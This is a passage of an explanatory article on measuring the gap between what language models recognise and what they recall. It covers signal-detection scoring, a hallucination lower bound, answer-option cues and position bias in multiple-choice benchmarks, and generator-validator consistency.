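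Predictions made in advance would provide better evidence. One test is to offer the model only the correct answer and the wrong answer it gave to the open question. Suppose it was asked for the capital of Australia and answered "Sydney" under greedy decoding. If the same answer strengths determine both results, it should choose Sydney over Canberra again. If the model often switches to the correct answer in such tests, the number of rival answers doesn't fully explain its errors. Either the open question failed to elicit the correct answer, or seeing that answer made it stronger. With sampled answers, some switching would happen by chance, so the examiner would have to repeat both questions many times.

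An examiner can also add options gradually. At a separation of 2, accuracy should fall from 82% with four options to 59% with 16 and 22% with 256, provided the new distractors are as strong as the rivals on the open question. The know-or-guess account predicts that the corrected score will stay the same. If accuracy follows the falling curve and recall continues it, a retrieval fault is not needed to explain the gap. If the model still picks the right answer from 256 strong candidates but rarely produces it, a retrieval fault is more likely.

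At a separation of 2 with 999 rivals, the correct answer comes first only 12% of the time, but it is among the ten strongest about 37% of the time. If an examiner samples many answers, the correct one should often turn up as a runner-up. Competition alone therefore can't easily explain an answer that the model reliably selects from a list of strong distractors but almost never generates in hundreds of samples.

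It is risky to assume that d′ measured in one task holds in another. For the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, Cacioli obtained a d′ of 3.31 from multiple choice but 1.39 from the model's confidence in its own open answers. Part of the difference may arise because multiple choice compares candidate answers to one question, while the confidence measure compares answers to different questions. Scores near 100% also make d′ imprecise, and this model scored 97.5% in multiple choice.

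### True/false tests and yes-bias

A true/false test shows no alternatives to the statement, so the answer depends on how much strength a statement needs before the model answers "true". This threshold is the *criterion*. A model with a low criterion has a *yes-bias*, which means it accepts most true statements and many false ones.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which studies when models decide to act, gives the standard formulas for separating the two quantities. Let *H* be the share of true statements that the model accepts and *F* the share of false statements that it accepts. Then

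d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations of the normal distribution. A criterion *c* of zero is neutral, and a negative one means a yes-bias.

Suppose model A accepts 90% of true statements and 10% of false ones, and model B accepts 99% and 41%. On true statements alone, B looks better. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of the scores on true and false statements, is 90% for A and 79% for B. But both separate true from false equally well, with a d′ of about 2.6. B just has a lower criterion (about −1.05, against 0 for A). Balanced accuracy therefore penalizes a biased model for its threshold.

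The criterion can change with the prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports experiments that deliberately shifted language models' response bias. In the 14 comparisons where no score was near its limit, the criterion moved reliably every time, while d′ moved reliably in only 3, and its average change across all 14 was 0.10. A yes-bias measured with one wording therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, and rewording the prompt can change the verification score with little change in how well the model discriminates.

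Balanced accuracy also assumes that true and false statements are equally common, which may not match how people use a model. Davidson and colleagues allow for this with a parameter α, the probability that a user proposes an incorrect answer. Their measure of recall is the average probability of a correct answer. Their measure of verification is

U = (1 − α) × P(accept a correct proposal) + α × P(reject an incorrect proposal)

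They then subtract max(α, 1 − α), which is the score of a model that always gives the more common verdict. If 10% of proposals are wrong, always answering "true" scores 0.9, so a useful verifier has to score higher.

GPT 5.4 with little reasoning stated the correct final score for 50% of NBA games from around 2013. It accepted 80% of correct proposals and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. With α = 0.5, its verification score is 0.84, or 0.34 after the subtraction. With α = 0.1, its score is 0.81, which is 0.09 below the score for always answering "true". The model is therefore useful for settling a dispute between two fans, but when checking the claims of a user who is nearly always right, it is less accurate than always agreeing.

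The subtracted score isn't directly comparable with recall because its maximum varies with α, from 0.5 when α = 0.5 to 0.1 when α = 0.1. Dividing the score by its maximum corrects for this. For the basketball scores, this gives 0.34/0.5 = 0.68, which is also the chance-corrected accuracy for two options. The gap is then 18 points, compared with 34 for the raw scores, with an uncertainty of about 10 points from the margins of error on the three rates.

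These figures also fit the strength account. The two verification rates imply a d′ of about 2.0. At that separation, the account predicts 50% recall if each game has about 30 equally plausible final scores. It also predicts that a model shown the right score and the wrong one together would choose correctly about 92% of the time. Davidson and colleagues instead consider separate verdicts on the two proposals. They estimate a 70% chance that the model accepts only the right one, a 10% chance that it accepts both and a 17.6% chance that it accepts neither. Separate verdicts therefore often leave a dispute unsettled when a direct choice might settle it.

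The paper also reports "affirmation bias", its term for the difference between how often a model accepts correct proposals and how often it rejects incorrect ones. More reasoning effort barely changed overall verification in the frontier models tested, but it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements.

### A lower bound on generation errors

The strength account explains how a model can recognize more than it recalls. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) relates the two abilities differently, proving that a model's rate of generating errors is roughly at least twice its rate of misjudging which answers are valid. This theorem generalizes a result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which covered facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. For these, the error rate after initial training should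 be at least about the share of facts that appear only once in the training data.

The theorem divides the plausible responses to each prompt into valid ones and errors, then builds a judge from the model's own probabilities. Let *E* be the smallest number of possible errors for any prompt. The judge calls a response valid if the model would generate it with a probability above 1/*E*. Half of the judge's test consists of valid responses drawn from the training distribution, and the other half of errors picked uniformly at random. The result is

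generation error ≥ 2 × judging error − V/E − δ

Here *V* is the largest number of valid responses for any prompt. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model generates responses above the judge's threshold and how often those responses occur in the training distribution.

The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. If the judge accepts an error, the model generates that error with a probability above 1/*E*, but the error makes up at most 1/(2*E*) of the judge's test for that prompt. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the judging error. If the judge rejects valid responses, the model gives each of them a probability of 1/*E* or less. A calibrated model must generate responses in this range about as often as they occur in the training distribution. Valid responses can contribute at most *V*/*E*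 to that frequency, because there are at most *V* of them per prompt. The rest must be errors.

Suppose a model has learned no birthdays and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. Each birthday question has 364 wrong answers, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date's probability is 1/365, just below the threshold, so the judge rejects every date. It is therefore wrong about every valid answer, and its judging error is 50%. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model generates a wrong date 99.7% of the time.

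The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors and that the prompts come from the same distribution as in training. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors when these assumptions fail. The inequality holds for any model, but it is informative only if *V*/*E* and δ are small. Initial training on text tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could reduce its training loss by rescaling its probabilities. Later training can make δ larger. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward.

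For multiple choice with one correct answer and *C* options, a version of the bound omits δ. The generation error is at least 2(1 − 1/*C*) times the lowest judging error that any model of the same family could achieve with any threshold. With four options the factor is 1.5, so if the lowest achievable judging error is 10%, at least 15% of the model's choices are wrong.

Neither version rules out a model that recognizes a fact it can't recall, because both set only a minimum for generation error. Suppose a model gives Sydney a probability of 0.65 as the capital of Australia and Canberra 0.35, and there are 1,000 possible wrong answers. The judge accepts Canberra, wrongly accepts Sydney and correctly rejects the other 999. Its judging error is 0.05%, but the model generates Sydney 65% of the time. Here δ and the bound are both zero, so the theorem holds. The judge's error is low because randomly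 chosen wrong answers are rarely Sydney. If Sydney were the only false statement in the test, the judge's error would be 50%.

Under the bound, a calibrated model whose judge is wrong 20% of the time must generate errors at least about 40% of the time when *V*/*E* is small. This is an average over prompts, so it doesn't set a minimum error rate for any particular fact. The judge uses the probability the model assigns to "Canberra" as an answer, not the model's reply to a true/false question. The theorem doesn't rule out the reverse gap either, because a model could generate "Canberra" reliably, pass the judge's test and still reply "false" to the statement.

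## Ruling out correct choices made without the fact

Chance correction removes the credit for blind guesses. But a model that doesn't know who won the 1964 Nobel Prize in Chemistry may still do better than chance at picking Dorothy Hodgkin from four names. The options may contain a cue, such as Hodgkin being the only woman. The model may know enough about the other three people to reject them. Or it may know only that the winner was a British crystallographer and pick the name that fits. It then gets full credit for recognition, and if it fails the open question, the fact adds to the measured gap.

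A cue can lead a model to the correct choice even when the model knows nothing relevant. Elimination and partial knowledge require the model to know something, but not the fact in the question. No single control can detect all three.

### Cues in the options

An examiner can check the options for cues by leaving out the question and seeing whether the model still picks the right one. The model's accuracy without the question is the *choices-only baseline*, which should be near chance if the options contain no cues.

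Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tested four open models on three multiple-choice benchmarks with the questions removed. The models saw a few solved examples, also without questions, and then chose from new sets of four options. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, they clearly beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer. LLaMA-2 70B reached 58.5% on HellaSwag, where the options are possible continuations of a scene. People wrote the correct continuations and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so LLaMA-2 may have relied on a difference in style.

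A model could also answer correctly without seeing the question because it remembers the test from its training data. To check this, the researchers gave the models questions with four blank or four identical options, so that only a memory of the answer letter could help. The models beat the baseline only once, and barely. Without the question, they also usually did worse when they judged the options one at a time than when they saw all four together, which suggests that they were comparing the options.

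Newer models can also choose correctly without seeing the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. All 12 scored well above chance when given only the options, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. In one ARC question, the options for what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle.

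But models also guess the missing question. In the reasoning that the 2025 study examined, correct choices often came with a guess at the question. On ARC, 83% of those guesses matched the original in meaning, compared with 9% of the guesses that came with wrong choices. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical benchmarks, found something similar on harder material. The strongest models it tested could reconstruct about 25% of the questions from the four options.

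A high choices-only score is hard to interpret because the model may still have used the fact. A model that sees only "Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne, Perth" can guess that the question asks for the capital of Australia and then answer it from memory. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in benchmarks, therefore asks the model to choose an option and then guess the question. A second model checks whether the guess matches the original question or at least requires the same knowledge.

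Prompting a model without the question shows which cues it finds unaided. To find out how much information the options contain, Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick correct answers from the options alone. They then tested it on questions held back from training:

| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy after training on options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
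| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |

MMLU-Pro expands MMLU's four options to ten with distractors from GPT-4 Turbo. This lowered the score expected from guessing but raised the score from cues. When prompted without the question, models do worse on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up part of HellaSwag, than on HellaSwag itself, but the trained model did better on GoldenSwag (93% against 87%). So a low choices-only score from a prompted model doesn't show that the options are free of cues. That score may still be more relevant to a claim about the prompted model, since a cue that takes thousands of training examples to find may not affect its answers. Without the training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro.

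### Removing the questions that leak

One remedy is to drop every question that a model can answer from the options alone. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tried this on 11,990 four-option questions that Ukraine uses to test candidates for appeal-court judgeships. Claude Haiku 4.5 was given only the options for each question, in eight random orders, and was right 38.3% of the time. It got 1,419 questions right in all eight orders, while random guessing would be expected to get fewer than one. Ovcharov then dropped the questions that Haiku had answered correctly in at least five orders, and a few without enough usable replies, which left 8,128.

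Without the questions, Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining items, which is below chance because the filter had kept the items Haiku got wrong. GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% on the same items, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3% in a later round of tests. Filtering with one model therefore does little to stop a stronger one from answering without the question. Rewriting the distractors didn't solve the problem either. It lowered choices-only accuracy to 16.8%, but options that reliably point away from the right answer are also a cue.

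The wording of the options explains much of this. For a question about what a child under 14 may do independently, the correct option is "perform minor everyday transactions" and a wrong option is "perform various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the Ukrainian civil code can recognize the first phrase as law without seeing the question. In LEXam, another set of law questions, the options are references such as "i and iii", and the same test gave chance-level results.

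The judges' questions and answers had been public since July 2024, so the models might have remembered them. To test this, Ovcharov hid one distractor and asked the models to supply it word for word, which they couldn't do from legal knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced 8.6% of the hidden distractors almost exactly, and GPT-5.4 reproduced 6.4%. But when shown only the choices, neither model was more likely to pick the right answer on items whose distractor it had reproduced. So the models had probably seen some of the test, but there is no evidence that this explains their choices-only scores.

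A test of simple facts should use bare names, dates or places as options. A model can check a full claim such as "Dorothy Hodgkin won the 1964 Nobel Prize in Chemistry" without seeing the question, but the name alone is neither true nor false. Names can still carry cues. For example, a model may prefer the most famous name, which in many tests will be right more often than chance.

### Position habits

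A model's preference for one answer position can look like use of a cue in the choices. In Ovcharov's choices-only test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, above chance. But it answered A on 92% of the items, and A was correct on 29% of them, so this preference alone would have produced a score of 28.7%.

To separate the habit from the content, Ovcharov placed the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn. Suppose a model ignores what the options say and picks position *j* with probability *q*ⱼ. When the correct answer is in position *j*, the model's accuracy is then simply *q*ⱼ. Since the four probabilities add up to 1,

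(q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄) / 4 = 1/4

The average over the four placements is therefore 25% however strong the position habit is, and anything above that must come from the content of the options. On 400 items, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 12.2% of the time when the correct answer came first and 65.0% when it came last. Its average was 35.7%, so it had a strong position habit but also used the content of the options. GPT-5.6 had almost no position habit and averaged 50.2%. Amazon's Nova Pro averaged 27.1%, which is too close to 25% to show that it used the content.

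Researchers disagree about the cause of the bias. According to *Bits or permutations?* (2026), Zheng and colleagues named the letters A to D as one main source. But when Ovcharov replaced the letters with Cyrillic ones or digits, Sonnet avoided the first position as much as before. Reasoning seems to reduce the bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt significantly reduced it in almost all the models tested. Adding solved examples had little effect on GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 but made the bias worse in some other models, possibly because the examples' correct answers were unevenly spread over the letters.

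Randomizing the position of the correct answer keeps a model's preference for one position from inflating its average score, but the preference still affects the result for each fact. A model that usually picks the last option will appear to recognize Hodgkin when she is listed last and not when she is listed first. A safer test shows the correct answer once in each position and requires the model to pick it every time. With four options, a model that guesses randomly each time has a (1/4)⁴, or about 0.4%, chance of passing, and one that always picks the same letter never passes. However, a model that always picks the only woman or the most famous name still passes whenever that choice is correct.

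### Does the model use the cue when it can see the question?

If a model can choose the correct answer without seeing the question, the options contain usable information. But when the model can read the question, it may still answer from knowledge of the fact rather than from that information.

Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested whether models rely on the options alone by using pairs of questions that share two options but have different answers. For example, "the sun" might answer one question and "the rain" the other. A model that uses only the options will give the same answer to both and score 50%. They extracted 820 such questions from six commonsense datasets and tested 12 models on them. The models' ranking was nearly the same as on the original datasets, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.91 in two versions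 of the experiment.

Balepur and Rudinger reasonably conclude that the models' ranks were not mainly due to cues. But a stable ranking is weaker evidence about the scores themselves, because the ranking would have stayed the same if cues had added ten points to every model's original score. Estimating the size of a recognition-recall gap requires the models' accuracy on the paired questions, not only their ranking.

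The Nobel Prize questions can use the same design. An examiner can keep Hodgkin, Woodward, Perutz and Lonsdale as the options and ask which of them received the chemistry prize in 1962, in 1964 and in 1965. If the model picks Hodgkin every time because she is the only female laureate among them or the name it knows best, it will get only the 1964 question right. Three correct answers would show that it connects the names with the years.

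An easier check uses mismatched questions. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) pairs each question with another question's options and counts how often the model picks the option that was originally correct. A model that uses the question should score at chance. If it scores well above chance, it is choosing from the options even when given a question. The paired design is better evidence when suitable questions exist, because this check tests the model's behavior on questions that make no sense.

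Subtracting the choices-only score from the ordinary score gives only a minimum for how much of the ordinary score reflects knowledge. On 400 of the legal items that survived the filter, GPT-5.6 scored 95.8% with the question and 52.4% without it. It can't have been right both ways on more than 52.4% of the items, so it was right only with the question on at least 43.4%. For the items it got right both ways, we can't tell from these scores whether it used the law, the cue or both.

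### Choosing by elimination

A model that knows Woodward won in 1965, Perutz won in 1962 and Lonsdale never won can choose Hodgkin for 1964 by elimination, without any stored connection between Hodgkin and that prize. Unlike a choice from cues, this depends on the question and on real knowledge, so the controls above won't detect it. The model could also choose correctly by elimination after each of the three changes of year in the last example.

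An early study suggests that models were bad at explicit elimination. Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023), in *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, gave GPT-3.5 and several LLaMA-2 and Falcon models two-option science and commonsense questions. They asked for the correct option in one test and the incorrect option in another. Anyone who can do one task can do the other, but every model did worse at picking the incorrect option on every dataset. On one science dataset, GPT-3.5's answers to the two tasks were consistent only 72.3% of the time, although it repeated its own choice of the correct option 98.2% of the time.

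Current models may still use elimination despite these results. The difference between the tasks was smaller in larger models, and some of the errors came from misunderstanding the instructions, with the model explaining why an option was right instead of why it was wrong. By 2025, models did eliminate options without being told to. In the choices-only reasoning that Balepur and colleagues examined, for example, a model rejected options because spiders don't eat grass and rabbits don't eat mice.

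#### "None of the above"

One way to test elimination is to replace the correct answer with "none of the above". With the options Lonsdale, Woodward, Perutz and "none of the above", the model has to reject all three names, or recall Hodgkin and notice that she is missing.

*None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on suitable MMLU questions, replacing the correct option with "none of the above". Accuracy typically fell by 30 to 50%. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 90.8% to 65.7%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 90.1% to 60.3%. Scores stayed close to the originals when "none of the above" replaced a distractor instead. The drop was much smaller in mathematics, where a model can work out the answer first and then find that it isn't listed.

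On about a quarter of the questions, DeepSeek-V3 apparently could pick the right answer when it was listed but could not reject all the distractors when it wasn't. It probably picked those answers because they seemed better than the other options, not because it had ruled out every alternative. For the questions it still got right, we can't tell whether it used elimination or recall, because both lead to "none of the above".

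A reluctance to choose "none of the above" could also explain part of the drop. Changing the phrase to "Answer not found" lowered GPT-4o mini's score from 47.6% to 37.6%, although the questions tested the same facts. After Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on such questions, its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when "none of the above" was correct but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was a distractor. A greater willingness to choose that option could explain part of this change, but not all of it, because the average of the two scores also rose, from 46.3% to 56.2%. Evaluators should include both types of question and report both scores.

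Replacing the correct answer with "none of the above" makes some questions ambiguous. If the correct answer to a question about prenatal development is "a fetus", removing it may leave "an embryo" as a defensible choice. Questions with "none of the above" as the correct answer are also harder for people. In one study of students that Tam and colleagues cite, average scores fell from 61.4% to 41.8% on such questions.

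#### Judging each option alone

Asking about one option at a time makes elimination harder, because the model can't infer that Hodgkin must be right after rejecting the others. It has to judge "Dorothy Hodgkin won the 1964 Nobel Prize in Chemistry" by itself. The pattern of its verdicts can then suggest how it made its choice in the ordinary test:

| Verdict on Hodgkin | Verdicts on the other three | Likely explanation of a correct choice |
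|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Rejects all | It can confirm the fact |
| Rejects | Rejects all | Elimination, or a high threshold for accepting anything |
| Accepts | Accepts one or two | Partial knowledge |
| Accepts | Accepts all | Yes-bias, so the verdicts say little |

Even the first pattern has another possible explanation. When asked about Hodgkin alone, a model that reasons before answering may think of Woodward and Perutz, reject both and settle on Hodgkin. Turning reasoning off makes this less likely.

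Separate judgments also agree better with open answers than ordinary multiple choice does. In the mathematics experiment by Chandak and colleagues, agreement with open answers was 0.43 for separate judgments and 0.26 for ordinary multiple choice. In about 85% of the cases where ordinary multiple choice and open answers disagreed, the model had solved the problem only when given the options. Mathematics has no stored fact to recognize, but the comparison shows how much seeing all the options together can help.

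### Partial knowledge

A model may know that the winner of the 1964 Nobel Prize in Chemistry was a woman without knowing her name. If Hodgkin and Lonsdale are the only women among the options, a guess between them is right half the time. If Lonsdale were not an option, knowing that the winner was a woman would be enough to choose correctly.

Chance correction subtracts too little when a model can eliminate wrong options without having the fact. If a model has none of the facts in a test but can always eliminate two of the four options, guessing between the other two still gives it a corrected score of 33%. With recall at zero, this would look like a 33-point gap between recognition and recall, although the model couldn't confirm any of the answers.

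In 1956, the psychologist Clyde Coombs and two colleagues proposed elimination scoring as a way to measure partial knowledge. People cross out every option they believe is wrong. With four options, they gain one point for each distractor they cross out and lose three points if they cross out the correct answer. Someone who crosses out options at random, each with the same probability *p*, scores 3*p* − 3*p* = 0 points on average.

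Balepur and colleagues used a related rule in *Artifacts or Abduction* to compare separate judgments with ordinary multiple choice. It assumes that the model guesses among the options it has accepted, or among all four if it has rejected everything. For the Hodgkin question, the two rules give these scores:

| Options the model keeps | Coombs's score | Expected accuracy of a guess |
|---|---|---|
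| Hodgkin | 3 | 100% |
| Hodgkin and Lonsdale | 2 | 50% |
| Hodgkin, Lonsdale and Perutz | 1 | 33% |
| All four | 0 | 25% |
| None | 0 | 25% |
| Lonsdale | −1 | 0% |

Unlike ordinary multiple choice, Coombs's scoring separates partial knowledge from ignorance and from a firm false belief. But it gives full marks to a model that crosses out the three distractors, even if the model knows nothing about Hodgkin, so it has to be combined with a direct test of the correct answer.

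Question writers can also choose distractors that block particular kinds of partial knowledge. If the distractors are Lonsdale, Rosalind Franklin and Helen Megaw, who were all female crystallographers in Britain, knowing that the winner was one too doesn't help the model choose. But the model could still answer correctly if it knew only that Hodgkin won a Nobel Prize at some point. Woodward and Perutz, who also won the chemistry prize, are better distractors for testing whether the model knows the year. No set of three distractors blocks every kind of partial knowledge, so it makes sense to test important facts with several sets.

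Accuracy will usually fall as the distractors get closer to the answer. This may be because the model has only partial knowledge, but on the strength account, a model can choose a close distractor over the correct answer even when it has stored the fact.

### The authorship study

All of these problems arise in Zhong and colleagues' study of academic authorship. For rarely cited papers, GPT-4o could name almost none of the authors but usually picked the correct author list. Whether this gap is mainly a failure of retrieval, as they conclude, depends on how the model chose among the lists.

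In the main test, GPT-4o saw a paper's title and year with four author lists of equal length, three of which contained randomly chosen names from the same field. Real coauthors often share a laboratory, a country or a long list of joint papers, while researchers chosen at random have rarely worked together and may come from different countries. GPT-4o might therefore pick the correct list because the names seem to belong together, without knowing who wrote the paper. It could also use clues in the title, for instance by choosing Japanese names for a paper about a Japanese river.

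Zhong and colleagues recognized that random names might be too easy and built two harder sets of distractors. In one, each distractor was the true list with a single author replaced by a random person from the same field. In the other, the first author stayed the same and one of the remaining authors was replaced by a real collaborator of the first author. For papers with a single author, all three distractors in this second set were collaborators. The chance-corrected results were:

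| Distractors | Papers with 0–2 citations | Papers with more than 4,096 citations |
|---|---|---|
| Random names from the field | 78.9% | 100% |
| One author replaced by a random name | 78.2% | 93.4% |
| One author replaced by a collaborator | 52.8% | 94.5% |

Every distractor in the second row contains all but one of the true authors. This design tests whether GPT-4o knows the complete team, but it may also introduce a new cue, so GPT-4o could have chosen correctly without that knowledge. Suppose the true authors are Adams, Baker and Clark, and the distractors are "Xu, Baker, Clark", "Adams, Young, Clark" and "Adams, Baker, Zhou". Each true author appears in three of the four lists, while Xu, Young and Zhou appear in only one each. The correct list is the only one whose names all appear in other lists, so anyone can find it without knowing the paper or the people.

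This cue works unless all three distractors replace the same author. It can't work for papers with one author, or for two-author papers in the collaborator version, where only the second author can change. For larger teams, it may have helped GPT-4o in both harder tests, but whether the model used it is unknown. GPT-4o could also have ruled out options where a random biologist didn't fit with the other authors, which would require some information about who works with whom.

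Zhong and colleagues don't report a control in which GPT-4o sees the four lists without the title and year. In the collaborator test, its score of 52.8% for rarely cited papers, corrected for guessing, is equivalent to about 65% correct. If it scored close to 25% without the title and year, the difference would have to come from a connection between the title and the authors. If it scored 60%, the options alone could explain almost the whole result. The paper's results are consistent with either outcome.

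The options may not fully explain the correct choices, because recognition in the collaborator test rises from 52.8% for the least cited papers to 94.5% for the most cited. Apart from differences in team size, there is no obvious reason why a cue that depended only on counting repeated names would get stronger with citations. GPT-4o probably uses something from its training data, which could be the authorship of the paper or knowledge of well-known researchers and their usual collaborators.

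The paper also reports that GPT-4o chose the correct list for 93.9% of the 8,342 papers on which open recall largely failed when the distractors were random, and for 76.9% when they were collaborators. These rates include lucky guesses, and correcting for chance lowers them to about 92% and 69%. Elsewhere the paper mistakenly compares the corrected score of 52.8% with a chance level of 25% instead of zero, which understates the evidence against blind guessing.

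The study supports the claim that GPT-4o picks the right authors far more often than it can name them, even when the alternatives are close. It also shows that much of the original recognition score for obscure papers depended on easy distractors. It doesn't establish that GPT-4o has stored who wrote 79%, or even 53%, of those papers, so it can't show how many of the failures on the open question come from failed retrieval.

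A better version could use four papers by the same first author, each with different coauthors. The four true author lists would be the options for all four titles. Every option would then name a real team, and a model that ignored the titles would average 25% accuracy. If the papers were also on similar topics, partial knowledge of who works on what would help much less.

### An order for the controls

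The controls that need no new questions are best run first. Each one below rules out an explanation that would make the later results harder to interpret.

| Control | Encouraging result | Result that suggests another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Put the correct answer in each position | The model picks it every time | Success depends on the position, so a habit explains some choices |
| 2. Remove the question | Accuracy averaged over all positions is near chance | Accuracy is well above chance, so the options contain a cue or reveal the question |
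| 3. Keep the options and change the question | The model picks the right option for each question | It keeps picking the same option, so it is following a cue or a preference |
| 4. Use closer distractors | Accuracy hardly changes | Accuracy falls, so partial knowledge or weak memory explains some choices |
| 5. Ask about each option alone | The model accepts only the correct answer | It rejects everything, which suggests elimination or a high threshold |

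The second control should use the same model as the main test, because a weaker one may miss the cue. A high score on this control is a reason to run the third control rather than drop the questions. The model will have reconstructed some of the questions and answered them from memory, so dropping those would remove facts it knows. If the examiner filters the questions, it helps to report the gap before and after filtering.

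If the model rejects every option in the fifth control, it helps to add "none of the above" as a choice. If the model chooses it even when the correct answer is present, its threshold for accepting an answer is probably too high. If the model chooses the correct answer when it is present and "none of the above" when it is absent, it can tell the answer from the distractors, though it may still do so by elimination.

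The controls are needed for individual facts as well as for averages. In the invented test of 1,000 facts, the model recognized 350 that it didn't recall. Suppose it finds the correct answer in every position for 300 of these, also answers correctly when the question changes for 240, and also accepts only the correct answer for 180. Those 180 are the best candidates for recall failure. The model may still have stored some of the other 170, since a high threshold or a confusing distractor can make it fail a control on a fact it has stored. Even the 180 don't yet count as encoded facts, because the model has only accepted a name that the examiner supplied and still has to produce the name itself.

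## Testing whether a model accepts its own answers

In the recognition tests so far, the model judged answers supplied by the examiner. It can also judge its own answers. Suppose a model replies "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. In a new conversation, the examiner repeats the question and asks whether "Sydney" is correct. The model acts as a *generator* in the first conversation and as a *validator* in the second. The simplest measure of *generator-validator consistency* is the share of its own answers that a model accepts.

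This measure needs no answer key, so it is cheap to collect. But a model that answers "Sydney" and then accepts "Sydney" is consistent and wrong. With an answer key, there are four possible outcomes, which *LUMOS* (2026) uses to score how well models check answers. Here are some invented results for 100 of a model's own answers:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers** | 55 | 5 | 60 |
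| **Wrong answers** | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The model's consistency is 80%, but only 70% of its verdicts are right: it accepts 55 correct answers and rejects 15 wrong ones. A perfect validator would accept all 60 correct answers and reject the other 40, so its consistency would be 60%. Higher consistency is therefore not always better. When a model's consistency is higher than its recall, it must be accepting some wrong answers.

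A validator that accepts everything has a consistency of 100%, and 60% of its verdicts are right, the same as the model's recall. Davidson and colleagues define a measure that subtracts a model's recall from the accuracy of its verdicts on its own answers. The result is 10 points in the example and zero for a model that accepts everything. They call the accuracy term "self-consistency", although calculating it requires an answer key.

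Models seem especially likely to accept their own wrong answers. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged the same set of wrong answers to questions about medical images. The set included answers from all six, and the prompts did not reveal which model had written each one. After adjusting for how readily each model accepts answers in general and how convincing each model's errors are, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it was the model's own. At those ratios, a model that accepted 40% of other models' wrong answers would accept about 61% to 85% of its own.

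A model can accept its own answers without recognizing its own writing. If generating and accepting answers both depend on the same answer strengths, the model will usually generate its strongest candidate and then accept it for the same reason. These questions test image reading as well as knowledge, so the effect may be larger or smaller for stored facts.

### Preventing a perfect score for always saying "correct"

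Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, proposed a systematic way to measure whether a model's answers are consistent with its judgments of them. In their opening example, from September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" to "what is 7+8?" but replied "False" when asked whether 7+8=15. They point out that if consistency only means accepting one's own answers, a validator that marks every answer "correct" gets a perfect score. They prevent this in two ways.

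For some tasks, the generator is randomly told to give a correct answer in half of the cases and an incorrect one in the other half. The validator then judges the answer without seeing that instruction. Let *r* be 1 if the generator was told to be correct and −1 if it was told to be incorrect, and let *v* be 1 if the validator outputs "true" and −1 if it outputs "false". The pair is consistent if *v* = *r*, so a validator that always outputs "true" scores 50%.

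For other tasks, the validator chooses between two options, and the researchers randomize their order, so always choosing option A also scores 50%. In one rewriting task, for example, the generator makes a sentence more humorous, and the validator picks the funnier of the two versions.

Li and colleagues tested four models in June 2023:

| Model | Average consistency | Consistency on factual questions |
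|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79.1% | 89.6% |
| text-davinci-003 | 77.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-4 | 75.8% | 95.3% |
| Alpaca-30B | 59.9% | 79.9% |

The averages are weak evidence about facts. GPT-4's average is low mainly because it scored 52.0% on a task about writing in line with an assigned persona and 62.0% on an arithmetic puzzle, where guessing would give 50%. Alpaca's average also includes a task on harmful questions that the other averages leave out. Alpaca averaged 61.5% on the five tasks given to all four models.

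The factual task used trivia questions without source documents, and its design limits what the 95.3% can show. The generator had to write one correct and one misleading answer in a single reply. For a question about Bruce Willis's real first name, it might write "Walter" as the correct answer and "John" as the misleading one. The validator then saw both answers and chose one. The pair counted as consistent if the validator chose the answer that the generator had offered as correct.

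Choosing between two answers is easier than accepting or rejecting one. A model might choose "Walter" over "John" but reject both when it judges them separately. The model also supplies its own distractor, which may be weak. Suppose a model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia and offers Perth as the distractor. It will probably choose Sydney again and count as consistent, although the test never compared Sydney with Canberra. Finally, a model asked for two answers at once may give a different first answer than it would to an ordinary question.

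Some of the measured inconsistency may also come from the generator. A model asked to write a wrong answer may write a correct one by accident. If the validator then accepts it, the verdict is right but the pair counts as inconsistent.

### Consistency in newer models

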